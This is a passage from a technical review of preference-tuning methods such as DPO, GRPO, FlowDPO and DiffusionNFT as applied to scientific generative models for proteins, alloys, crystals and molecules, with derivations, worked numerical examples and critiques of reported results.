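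The team then used StableESM to redesign a multicopper oxidase, an enzyme that wasn't in the preference data. In the laboratory, the designed mutants performed at least as well as the natural enzyme at normal, high and extreme temperatures. A mutant that only matches the natural enzyme is no gain in stability, but it shows that the model's changes didn't break the protein, as mutations easily can.

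Datasets of this size create a practical problem because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sequences. A thousand variants of one protein make about 500,000 pairs. A million measurements spread evenly over 1,000 proteins make about 500 million pairs, even if one compares only variants of the same protein.

Ferragu and colleagues cut this number by comparing only sequences with similar mutations. They argue that comparing close variants isolates the effect of a few mutations, whereas comparing distant ones mixes the effects of many. Their method, g-DPO, groups variants so that the members of each group differ at a limited set of positions. It then draws a few sequences from a group, hides all the positions where any of them differ, and runs the model once. This gives approximate probabilities for every sequence drawn, so one run on four sequences yields six comparisons.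 Scoring a single sequence with such a model usually takes one run per position.

Researchers tested g-DPO on measured variants of three proteins: 462 of an antibody fragment against the COVID-19 virus, 474 of the enzyme haloalkane dehalogenase, and 76 of a fragment of the cancer drug trastuzumab. They used a larger set of 1,833 antibody variants to test how the speed scales. g-DPO converged 1.7 to 5.4 times faster than ordinary DPO. The proteins designed with the two methods had nearly the same distribution of predicted properties. When the researchers made some of the proteins and measured enzyme stability and trastuzumab expression, they found no significant difference between the methods.

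Many of the possible pairs are therefore redundant, but not all, since the model's predictions got worse when Ferragu and colleagues made the groups very small. The single run also has a drawback. Within one draw, the score of a sequence is a sum of separate terms, one for each hidden position, so it can't represent two mutations that help only in combination. Yet such combined effects are one of the reasons Ferragu and colleagues give for comparing close variants.

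### Calculations from physics

A new alloy has no known correct answer to compare against, and laboratory tests are slow. *Preference Learning from Physics-Based Feedback* (Ghosh, Holgate and colleagues, 2025) takes its preferences from a thermodynamic calculation instead. The goal was to find superalloys for very high temperatures in which small grains of a more ordered crystal, B2, are embedded in a body-centred cubic (BCC) metal. Three language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were trained by likelihood to write a BCC composition, a B2 composition and a volume share for the B2.

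A program called Thermo-Calc then predicted which phases each proposed alloy would form between 373 and 2,273 kelvin. The reward subtracts penalties for breaking four rules, in order of importance:

| Rule | Penalty if broken |
|---|---|
| BCC and B2 must exist together at some temperature | 1,000 |
| BCC must solidify first | 100 |
| B2 must still exist at 373 K | 10 |
| Other phases must stay at or below 10% | 1 |

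The reward also subtracts the smallest mismatch between the spacings of the two crystals, typically between 0.0000001 and 0.1 ångströms. The team sampled 5,000 alloys from each fitted model and paired the top quarter by reward with 100 randomly chosen lower-ranked alloys.

The average reward rose from −216 to −176 for Llama and from −220 to −207 for Gemma, but fell from −219 to −269 for OLMo. An alloy loses 1,000 points for breaking the first rule, so these averages mostly reflect how often the two phases fail to coexist. Llama's average would rise by the same 40 points if about four more alloys in every hundred passed that rule and nothing else changed. In direct comparisons, the tuned Llama beat its fitted version 52% of the time and lost 45% of the time.

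The way the pairs were built may explain part of this modest result. An average of −216 means that at most about 22% of the fitted model's alloys broke the first rule, which is the most important one. At least seven in ten of the lower-ranked alloys therefore passed it, and the pairs that contain them carry no information about that rule. Some of these alloys may differ from the winner only by a tiny fraction of an ångström in mismatch. The reward formula gives such a difference almost no weight, but DPO uses only the ranking within each pair, so it treats these pairs like any others.

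Thermo-Calc is itself a proxy. Ghosh and colleagues note that its predictions become less reliable for alloys of many elements in regions its databases cover poorly. A search for new alloys is likely to end up in those regions.

Ranking protein shapes by energy raises a different problem. A protein in solution keeps changing shape, and a generator such as the one in *EPO* is meant to reproduce the whole mixture of shapes. At equilibrium, a shape with energy $E$ occurs with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. If a protein has two shapes whose energies differ by $kT$, it spends about 73% of its time in the lower-energy one. But in a ranking by energy, the lower-energy shape always wins, so training on these labels pushes the model past 73% towards producing only that shape, even though every label is correct.

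EPO tries to soften this by ranking whole lists. It draws several shapes from the current model, computes their energies with a force field (a formula for the forces between atoms), and sorts them. If the tuned model gives three sorted shapes the scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, training raises the probability of the observed order,

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}} .$$

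The middle shape loses to the first and beats the last, so the pressure on its probability is less one-sided than in a set of pairs where it always loses. But a list contains only the order of the energies, not their size, so the model can't learn from it that the right share is 73%. *EPO* acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to reach the true mixture.

The table compares generated and simulated motion for chains of four amino acids. The numbers measure the difference between two distributions, and lower is better.

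| | Bond rotations | Slowest motion |
|---|---|---|
| A second simulation of the same length | 0.076 | 0.201 |
| Fitted model | 0.109 | 0.230 |
| Tuned on pairs | 0.110 | 0.237 |
| Tuned on lists | 0.107 | 0.226 |
| Tuned on lists, deterministic sampler | 0.132 | 0.247 |

Tuning on lists improved the model slightly, while tuning on pairs left it slightly worse than before. Every figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gain from lists could be chance. On larger proteins, agreement with simulation about which parts of the protein touch water rose from 0.29 to 0.44, but agreement about weak contacts fell from 0.51 to 0.45.

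The last row of the table shows how much tuning depends on the candidates. EPO normally adds fresh noise during sampling, which lets a sample cross into a shape that the fitted model rarely produces. The deterministic sampler instead follows a fixed path from each random starting point, and tuning with it clearly made the model worse. On the larger proteins, however, strong noise made the structures collapse, so the team had to reduce the noise a hundredfold, and they blame this for the smaller gains on those proteins.

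### Scores from a neural network

If even physics-based calculations are too slow or too uncertain, a team can use a learned score, such as Park and colleagues' classifier for EGFR inhibitors or a protein-structure network's confidence in its own prediction. These scores are fast, but they are unreliable where their training data has gaps.

*APO* relies least on outside evidence, since most of its signal comes from the model it tunes. The model samples a group of structures for one input, and its own encoder converts each structure into a list of numbers. A program then compares the lists to find the direction they most share. Structures whose lists point in that direction get a higher reward. A second reward, based on how densely the atoms are packed, is meant to exclude overlapping atoms and irregular crystals.

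The idea is that correct structures resemble one another, while wrong ones differ in their errors. Where that holds, agreement among candidates is a useful guide. But if six of eight candidates share the same mistake, the consensus is wrong, and training makes the two correct structures less likely. APO's mathematical argument depends on the assumption that the true structure forms the main cluster. That is a strong assumption for a set like MPTS-52, where the fitted model gets fewer than one crystal in five right.

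*APO* nevertheless reports slightly higher match rates than FlowDPO, 63.05% against 62.47% on MP-20 and 21.14% against 20.27% on MPTS-52, without using any true structures in the tuning stage. Inconsistencies in the paper are good reasons to wait for a replication. It gives the MP-20 match rate before tuning as 58.94% in one place and 42.5% in another, and after tuning as 63.05% and 68.7%. The group size is 8 in the main text and 16 in the appendix. The packing reward is also defined as an entropy, so raising it would raise the entropy, although the paper describes the method as lowering it. Without the code, it isn't clear which reward produced the results.

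### How often the labels are right

Measuring the accuracy of a ranking made without ground truth requires cases where the truth is available but hidden from the scorer. Liang and Liu (2026) ran such a test in *Shared Physics Responses Recover Hidden Rankings in Neural Operator Libraries*. They ranked the predictions that several trained neural operators, networks that predict the solution of a physical equation from its inputs, made for the same input. They didn't tune any model on the rankings, so their result is about the labels only.

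A natural score is the equation's residual. One puts the prediction into the equation and measures how far the two sides are from balancing. A perfect solution has a residual of zero, so it seems that a smaller residual should mean a better prediction. A simple equation shows why this can fail. Let the true solution satisfy $-u'' = f$ between 0 and $\pi$, with $u = 0$ at both ends, and compare two predictions:

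| Prediction | Size of its error | Size of its residual |
|---|---|---|
| Truth plus $0.1 \sin x$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Truth plus $0.01 \sin 10x$ | 0.01 | 1 |

The second prediction is ten times more accurate, but its residual is ten times as large. Taking the second derivative multiplies the amplitude of a wave $\sin kx$ by $k^2$, so the residual exaggerates fine ripples and understates broad, smooth errors. To rank the predictions properly, one has to work out what error in the solution would have caused the residual.

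Liang and Liu do this once for the whole group. They average the candidates, or pick the most central one, to get an anchor $w$. If the equation has the form $A(u) = 0$, and $L$ is its linear approximation near $w$, they solve

$$L\,\delta = -A(w)$$

and take $q = w + \delta$ as a stand-in for the truth. This is one step of Newton's method. They then rank every candidate by its distance from $q$.

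The stand-in doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Write $t$ for the true solution and $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two candidates. The difference between their squared errors is

$$\|t-y_2\|^2 - \|t-y_1\|^2 = \|y_2\|^2 - \|y_1\|^2 + 2\,\langle t,\, y_1-y_2\rangle .$$

The truth appears only in the last term, where it is multiplied by the difference between the candidates. Any part of the truth that doesn't overlap with that difference has no effect on which candidate wins. For eight candidates, the ranking depends on at most seven numbers about the truth, even if the full solution has thousands of grid points.

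The main test used two equations, one for a simple fluid and one for a reacting, diffusing chemical. Liang and Liu trained two kinds of network and formed eight groups of eight saved models, which gave 1,920 combinations of group and input. Excluding ties, the method ordered 99.59% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.83% for the raw residual and 50% for guessing. It chose a best candidate, or one practically equal to it, 99.01% of the time, compared with 42.66% for the residual.

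Most of its errors were on pairs with small gaps. Among the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps, it was right 97.8% of the time. This is consistent with a bound that follows from the formula above. If the relevant part of $q$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the estimated difference between two candidates' squared errors is off by at most $2\varepsilon\,\|y_1-y_2\|$. The bound justifies a minimum gap, because any pair whose estimated difference exceeds it is certain to be ranked correctly. For one class of reaction-diffusion equations, Liang and Liu show how to compute such a bound without knowing the truth, and all 672 pairs they checked exceeded it by a wide margin.

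The method also failed in two ways that matter for a preference stage. In one group, two extreme predictions pulled the average so far from the rest that the method found the exact winner for only 67 of 240 inputs. It found the winner for all 240 when the most central candidate replaced the average as the anchor. In a test with shock waves, the correction gave physically possible pressures in only 22 of 35 cases until the team limited the step size. Both problems could easily arise with samples from a half-trained generator, since some may be extreme.

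A more basic objection is that the stand-in $q$ was at least as accurate as the best candidate in all 1,920 combinations. Anyone who can compute $q$ could use it as the prediction, or fit the model to it directly, and skip the ranking. The ranking is useful mainly when $q$ is accurate enough to compare candidates but not to replace them. Liang and Liu found this in a two-dimensional gas flow, where the equation didn't exactly match the data. The method made all ten comparisons correctly, but $q$ was more accurate than the best candidate in only four. Ten comparisons are too few to tell how common that situation is.

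The 99.59% may also not apply fully to candidates from a single model. Samples from one generator may differ less than predictions from separately trained networks, which would make more of the comparisons close. The method also needs the governing equation, and there is no comparable equation for whether an alloy can be made or a molecule will bind.

### Pairs drawn once or drawn again

Jiao and colleagues drew their candidates once, as did Ghosh and colleagues, while EPO and APO draw new ones as the model changes. Old pairs become less relevant as the model stops making the mistakes shown in the losing outputs and starts making others that no pair covers. New pairs avoid this problem, but every new output needs a score. Scoring takes little compute when the score is a distance to a stored structure or an energy from a force field. When the score is a laboratory measurement, each round requires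 making and testing new proteins, so laboratory preferences are nearly always fixed.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested language models and found that whether redrawing the pairs helps depends on the model. Their fixed pairs used answers from an existing public collection, and their fresh pairs used answers from the model being trained. The same scoring model labelled both sets. The figures below are percentages of questions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

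| Model | Before tuning | After fixed pairs | After fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.59 | 27.73 | 34.04 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.12 | 20.77 | 13.70 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.81 | 5.97 | 4.21 |

Fresh preference pairs helped Llama-3 three times as much as fixed ones. They helped Zephyr less than half as much as fixed pairs did, and they made Phi-2 worse. But fresh pairs helped Zephyr more than fixed ones when they came after a first round on fixed pairs. A second round on fresh pairs raised Zephyr's score from 20.77 to 33.28, while a second round on fixed pairs raised it only to 23.77.

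Sun and colleagues explain this with two phases of training. A model whose own answers are mostly poor first needs varied examples from elsewhere to learn what a good answer looks like. Once its answers are good enough, it gains more from comparisons among them. Their proposed test for when to switch estimates whether the outside answers or the model's own are closer to the kind of text the scorer rates highly.

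These results are about chat answers, and none of the studies discussed here ran the same experiment on a scientific model. The closest comparison is between EPO and ConfDiff, a protein generator trained on a fixed set of shapes with precomputed energies or forces. On fast-folding proteins, EPO's average difference from simulation was smaller for the slowest motion (0.32, against 0.38 for the better ConfDiff model) but larger for the overall size of the protein (0.28 against 0.26). The two also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of fresh pairs.

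Sun and colleagues' experiment also changes two things at once, because their fixed pairs are both older and from other sources. Pairs drawn once from the fitted model, as in FlowDPO, are fixed but still contain the model's own mistakes. In that respect they resemble the fresh pairs in the table, while StableESM's laboratory data resemble the fixed ones. If the two-phase explanation carries over, outside examples should help most where the fitted model is weak. FlowDPO already applies a version of that rule to each composition, using the true crystal as the winner in every pair when none of the model's five candidates comes close to it.

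## How preferences change the model

Scores or pairs affect the model only when an update uses them to change its probabilities. Most update rules in use start from the same objective, which has an exact solution.

### One objective and its solution

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to output $y$ for input $x$, and let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the tuned model's probability. With a reward $r(x,y)$, the objective is to maximize

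$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The first term is the average reward of the tuned model's outputs. The second average is the KL divergence from the reference model, written $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence.

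Rafailov and colleagues prove the solution in a few lines. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. If one substitutes this into the objective, the reference model cancels and leaves

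$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best tuned model is therefore the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. An output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so a deterministic regressor can't be tuned this way.

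Suppose the reference model predicts a single number, with a normal distribution of mean 8 and standard deviation 1. The truth is 10, and the reward is minus the squared error. The solution is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-8)^2}{2} - \frac{(y-10)^2}{\beta}\right),$$

which is another normal distribution, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{8 + 20/\beta}{1 + 2/\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1 + 2/\beta}.$$

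| | Mean | Standard deviation | Average squared error | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 8.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 8.33 | 0.91 | 3.61 | 0.06 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 9.33 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 9.90 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 2.86 |

As $\beta$ falls, the predictions become more accurate and the spread shrinks. The same formulas combine a forecast of 8 with a measurement of 10 whose error variance is $\beta/2$, so this reward, like a new measurement, always narrows the estimate.

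The narrowing happens even if the original spread was right. Suppose real outcomes for this input scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reference model reproduces that scatter. The average reward for predicting $y$ is then $-(y-10)^2 - 1$. The constant $-1$ doesn't affect tuning, so with $\beta = 1$ the tuned model again has a standard deviation of 0.58. Its squared error is lower than before, but it is badly overconfident.

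### What β means

In the solution, $\beta$ determines how much a difference in reward changes the odds between two outputs. If one output's reward is $\Delta r$ higher than another's, tuning multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. In the example, predictions of 9 and 8 have rewards of −1 and −4, a difference of 3. With $\beta = 1$, the odds in favour of 9 grow about twentyfold, and with $\beta = 10$ they grow by only 35%.

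$\beta$ is measured in units of reward, so a value from one paper means little in another. Changing rainfall from millimetres to centimetres divides every squared error by 100, and $\beta$ has to shrink by the same factor to give the same model. Notation also varies. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, write the weight of the KL penalty as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ permits more movement, but the optimum they print beneath that formula in their review of standard DPO follows the opposite convention.

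Adding the same amount to every reward for one input doesn't change the solution or any comparison. This helps in science because calculated energies often have an offset. If a program overestimates the energy of every structure of one compound by the same 0.2 electronvolts, the error cancels. An error that varies between structures of the same compound doesn't cancel, and a KL penalty only limits how far the model can shift toward structures whose rewards are too high.

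The choice of reference model matters as much as $\beta$. Tutunov and colleagues show that many published variants of DPO amount to putting a different distribution in its place. One of them, DICE, uses the model from the previous round of tuning. Suppose a team does this with the same reward each time. Every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $k$ rounds the result is

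$$\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{k r/\beta}.$$

Ten rounds with $\beta = 1$ therefore give the same model as one round with $\beta = 0.1$, with a mean of 9.90 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Each round looks cautious on its own, but nothing keeps the model close to the one the team originally fitted.

### Learning from pairs

A team that has only preference pairs doesn't know $r$. DPO fills the gap with the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which assumes that every output has a hidden reward and that

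$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Rearranging the solution gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, which can replace both rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output, which is infeasible for a protein or a weather map. But the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel because both outputs in a pair share the same input. The cancellation therefore requires the winner and loser to answer the same input.

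What remains is a probability for each label that depends only on the tuned model and the reference model. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and let $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measure how far training has raised the log-probability of $y$. Maximizing the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma(M), \qquad M = \beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big].$$

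The quantity $M$ is the pair's margin. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

so each step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight that falls as the margin grows. At the start, the two models are identical, the margin is zero and the weight $\sigma(-M)$ is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters. A simpler baseline that raised winners and lowered losers without it produced text that repeated one word over and over.

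They used $\beta = 0.1$ by default. With that value, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only when the winner's probability has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion relative to the loser's. The factor is so large because these are probabilities of whole outputs. For a sequence of 100 tokens, it takes a relative change of about 25% per token. For one day of weather in WeatherCraft's format, which takes 37,800 tokens, 0.06% per token would be enough. The same $\beta$ therefore allows much less change per token when outputs are long.

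Bradley–Terry assumes that the worse output sometimes wins, and DPO infers the size of the reward gap from how often this happens. Human raters do sometimes prefer the worse output, but when labels are computed from distance to the truth, the closer candidate wins every time, however small the difference. No finite reward gap fits a 100% win rate, so DPO trained on such labels no longer targets the solution in the table above. In the one-number example, a model that can move only its mean overshoots 10.

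### When the probability is out of reach

DPO needs $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A token model provides it as a sum, but for a flow or diffusion model it takes a costly calculation along the whole path from noise to output. Wallace and colleagues found a substitute for image generators, Diffusion-DPO, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) summarizes. Jiao and colleagues extended the derivation to flow models in FlowDPO. It has four steps:

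1. Replace the probability of the finished output with the probability of the whole path that led to it. For a path of $T$ steps, the log-ratio between the tuned model and the reference model is a sum of $T$ terms, one per step.
2. Pick one step at random instead of computing them all. The sum equals $T$ times the average term. Because $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average loss over random steps is at least as large as the loss for the full path, so lowering it also lowers a ceiling on the loss one cares about.
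3. Create the half-finished output at that step by mixing the finished one with fresh noise, as in the fitting stage, instead of running the sampler. This is an approximation, since the model's own route to that output may pass through different points.
4. Treat each step as a Gaussian of fixed width. Its log-probability is then minus a squared error, up to constants, and the log-ratio becomes a difference between two squared errors.

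In the notation used for ReAl's refiner, let $z_\tau = (1-\tau)z_0 + \tau y$ be a point between noise $z_0$ and output $y$. The velocity error of a model at that point is

$$e_\theta(y) = \big\| v_\theta(z_\tau, \tau \mid x) - (y - z_0) \big\|^2 .$$

The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(B\big[\,\big(e_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - e_\theta(y_w)\big) - \big(e_{\text{ref}}(y_l) - e_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]\Big), \qquad B = \beta T.$$

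Each inner difference is the tuned model's improvement over the reference model at reconstructing one output, and training favors a larger improvement for the winner than for the loser. Diffusion-DPO has the same form but uses errors in the predicted noise instead of the velocity. *EPO* uses $B(e_{\text{ref}} - e_\theta)$ to score each structure in its ranked lists.

Suppose both errors start at 0.50, and training lowers the winner's to 0.49 and raises the loser's to 0.51. The bracket is then 0.02. With $B = 200$, the value Jiao and colleagues used for antibodies, the margin is 4 and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.02. With $B = 2000$, their value for crystals, a bracket of 0.002 would have the same effect. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two improvements, it can also fall while both errors rise, provided the loser's rises more.

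Zheng, Chen and colleagues argue in *DiffusionNFT* (2025) that the approximations in Diffusion-DPO introduce a systematic bias. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a variant, D3PO, that avoids the third step by taking its noisy points from the model's own sampling path. It isn't clear how large the bias is in practice. Jiao and colleagues tried FlowDPO's loss on three versions of the crystal model, which mix noise and data in different ways, and it still improved all three. On MPTS-52, the match rates of the two initially weaker versions rose from 12.2% to 14.8% and from 17.4% to 22.4%.

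A molecule needs both kinds of loss because its atoms have continuous positions and discrete types, such as carbon or oxygen. *MolFORM* (Huang and Zhang, 2025) tunes a generator that designs drug molecules to fit a protein pocket. For the positions, it compares squared errors, as above. For the types, the program replaces some at random, and the model assigns probabilities to the original types. The loss compares the log-probabilities of those original types under the tuned and reference models, so this half resembles ordinary DPO. The weight on the type loss grows in proportion to $1/(1-t)$ as $t$ goes from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished molecule), so it is ten times as large at $t = 0.9$ as at the start. A third term compares the overall shapes of the two sets of atoms.

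The preferences came from Vina, a docking program that estimates how strongly a molecule binds. After tuning, the average docking score improved from −7.50 to −8.13, where lower is better. Both measures of clashing atoms fell by roughly 40%, and diversity barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.77. The docking gain is limited as evidence of better binding because Vina also supplied the preference labels. The tuned molecules score better than the known binders in the test set, which average −7.45, but this probably reflects Vina's scoring more than the molecules' actual binding strength. The drop in clashes is better evidence of improvement because the pairs weren't ranked by clashes.

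### Learning from groups of scores

When scoring is cheap, a team can skip pairs and use the rewards themselves. The model draws new candidates, a program scores them, and the update raises the probability of the good ones. The basic tool is an identity behind REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the average reward is

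$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The baseline $b$ can be any number that doesn't depend on $y$. It leaves the average of the gradient estimate unchanged because probabilities always sum to one, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero. A good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. Without one, if all rewards are negative, the update pushes down the probability of every candidate it draws, and most of these pushes cancel only when averaged over many draws.

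PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward. Leave-one-out REINFORCE needs no critic. For each candidate in a group of $G$, it uses the average reward of the other $G-1$:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

The result $A_i$ is the candidate's *advantage*. The estimate stays unbiased because a candidate's baseline doesn't include its own reward. *Back to Basics* (2024) credits the idea to Kool and colleagues (2019) and applies it to preference tuning of language models. *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes a way to include the KL penalty by subtracting it from the reward before computing the advantages, which gives $r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

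GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to save the memory that PPO spends on its critic, compares each candidate with the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Suppose the model from the one-number example, with mean 8, draws four candidates.

| Candidate | Reward | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
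|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | −9.00 | −5.13 | −1.58 | −6.83 |
| 8.0 | −4.00 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| 8.5 | −2.25 | +1.63 | +0.50 | +2.17 |
| 9.5 | −0.25 | +3.63 | +1.12 | +4.83 |

Both methods lower the probability of 7.0, raise that of 8.5 and 9.5, and barely change that of 8.0. For a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 1, the gradient of $\log \pi$ with respect to the mean is $y - 8$. Multiplying each candidate's gradient by its leave-one-out advantage and averaging gives 3.79. The exact slope of the average reward is 4, so these four candidates happen to give a good estimate.

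The leave-one-out advantages are exactly 4/3 of the differences from the group mean, and the learning rate can absorb that constant factor. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation matters more. It puts easy and hard inputs on the same scale, which helps when rewards range from −1 to −1,000, but it also inflates trivial differences. For example, if four crystals have predicted energies of 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103 electronvolts per atom, and the predictions are uncertain by 0.05, their order is close to random. GRPO still gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as those in the table, while the largest leave-one-out advantage is 0.002.

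*OR Else* (2026) notes that the usefulness of GRPO's advantages depends on the group size and on how varied the rewards are. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator of the advantage to prevent division by zero. In a scientific application, the known error of the score might be a better constant, because differences smaller than the error would then lead to small updates.

GRPO also limits the size of each update. Let $\rho_i$ be a candidate's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The objective for one group is

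$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\!\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, \widehat{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding further increases in a good candidate's probability once it has risen by 20%, and further decreases in a bad candidate's probability once it has fallen by 20%. Clipping measures these changes from a recent version of the model, so they can add up without limit over many updates, and only the KL term penalizes movement away from the fitted model.

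That term has to be an estimate, because the exact divergence is a sum over all outputs. A common estimate for a sampled output uses $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = u - 1 - \log u .$$

Over the tuned model's samples, $u$ averages to 1 and $-\log u$ averages to the KL divergence, so the estimate is right on average. It is also never negative, whereas $-\log u$ alone can be. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO puts this term in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and that it typically draws many more candidates per input than PPO because it evaluates each candidate only against the others in its group.

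For token models, the program applies the ratio and the clipping to each token, but every token in an output gets the same advantage. *FIPO* (2026) criticizes this uniform credit because it ignores what each step contributed. If a 15-day forecast goes wrong on day 9, the eight good days before it receive the same penalty, which is one reason to branch rollouts into a tree. *OR Else* describes a bias in standard GRPO that can favour longer answers. This bias matters less for forecasts because weather maps all have the same number of tokens, but molecules written as strings vary in length.

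### Groups without likelihoods

GRPO is hard to apply to flow models because their usual sampler is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, and their log-probabilities take a lot of compute. FlowGRPO, by Liu and colleagues, solves both problems by adding noise at every step of sampling. Each small step then has a Gaussian distribution, whose log-probability is easy to compute, and GRPO can treat the steps like tokens.

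Zheng and colleagues point out that this training has to store the whole sampling path and can use only simple noisy samplers, which give lower-quality samples than deterministic ones for the same amount of computation. Their alternative, DiffusionNFT (negative-aware fine-tuning), trains on finished outputs and never computes a likelihood.

It begins by converting each reward into a number $q$ between 0 and 1:

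$$q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{scale}},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

If the scale is the group's standard deviation, the four candidates in the table get $q$ values of 0, 0.48, 0.75 and 1. One can read $q$ as the probability that a candidate belongs to an imaginary set of good samples, and $1-q$ as the probability that it belongs to the bad set.

Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the velocity of the model that drew the samples, $d = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$ the change made by training, and $u = y - z_0$ the target velocity used in ordinary flow matching. The loss is

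$$q\,\big\|v_{\text{old}} + \gamma d - u\big\|^2 + (1-q)\,\big\|v_{\text{old}} - \gamma d - u\big\|^2 .$$

The first term fits a good sample in the usual way. The second applies the change in reverse, so that fitting a bad sample pushes the model away from it. Zheng and colleagues call the constant $\gamma$ by the letter $\beta$, although it isn't the weight of a KL penalty. Multiplying out the squares shows what the loss does:

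$$\big\|v_{\text{old}} - u\big\|^2 + \gamma^2\|d\|^2 - 2\gamma\,(2q-1)\; d\cdot(u - v_{\text{old}}) .$$

The first part doesn't depend on $d$. The second penalizes any change. The third rewards movement towards the sample if $q > 0.5$ and away from it if $q < 0.5$. It has no effect if $q = 0.5$.

Suppose half the samples passing through some point are good and have an average velocity of 3, while the other half are bad and average 1. The old model's velocity there is 2. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss is smallest at a velocity of 3, the average of the good samples. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it is smallest at 12, far beyond any real sample. Zheng and colleagues used both values, the smaller one to raise the reward faster. The smaller value remains usable because training takes only a limited number of steps towards the minimum before it draws new samples.

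The DiffusionNFT experiments are on image generation. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right arrangement, DiffusionNFT raised a model's score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while FlowGRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in elapsed time. The starting score of 0.24 is artificially low because it was measured without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that raises the untuned model's score to 0.63.

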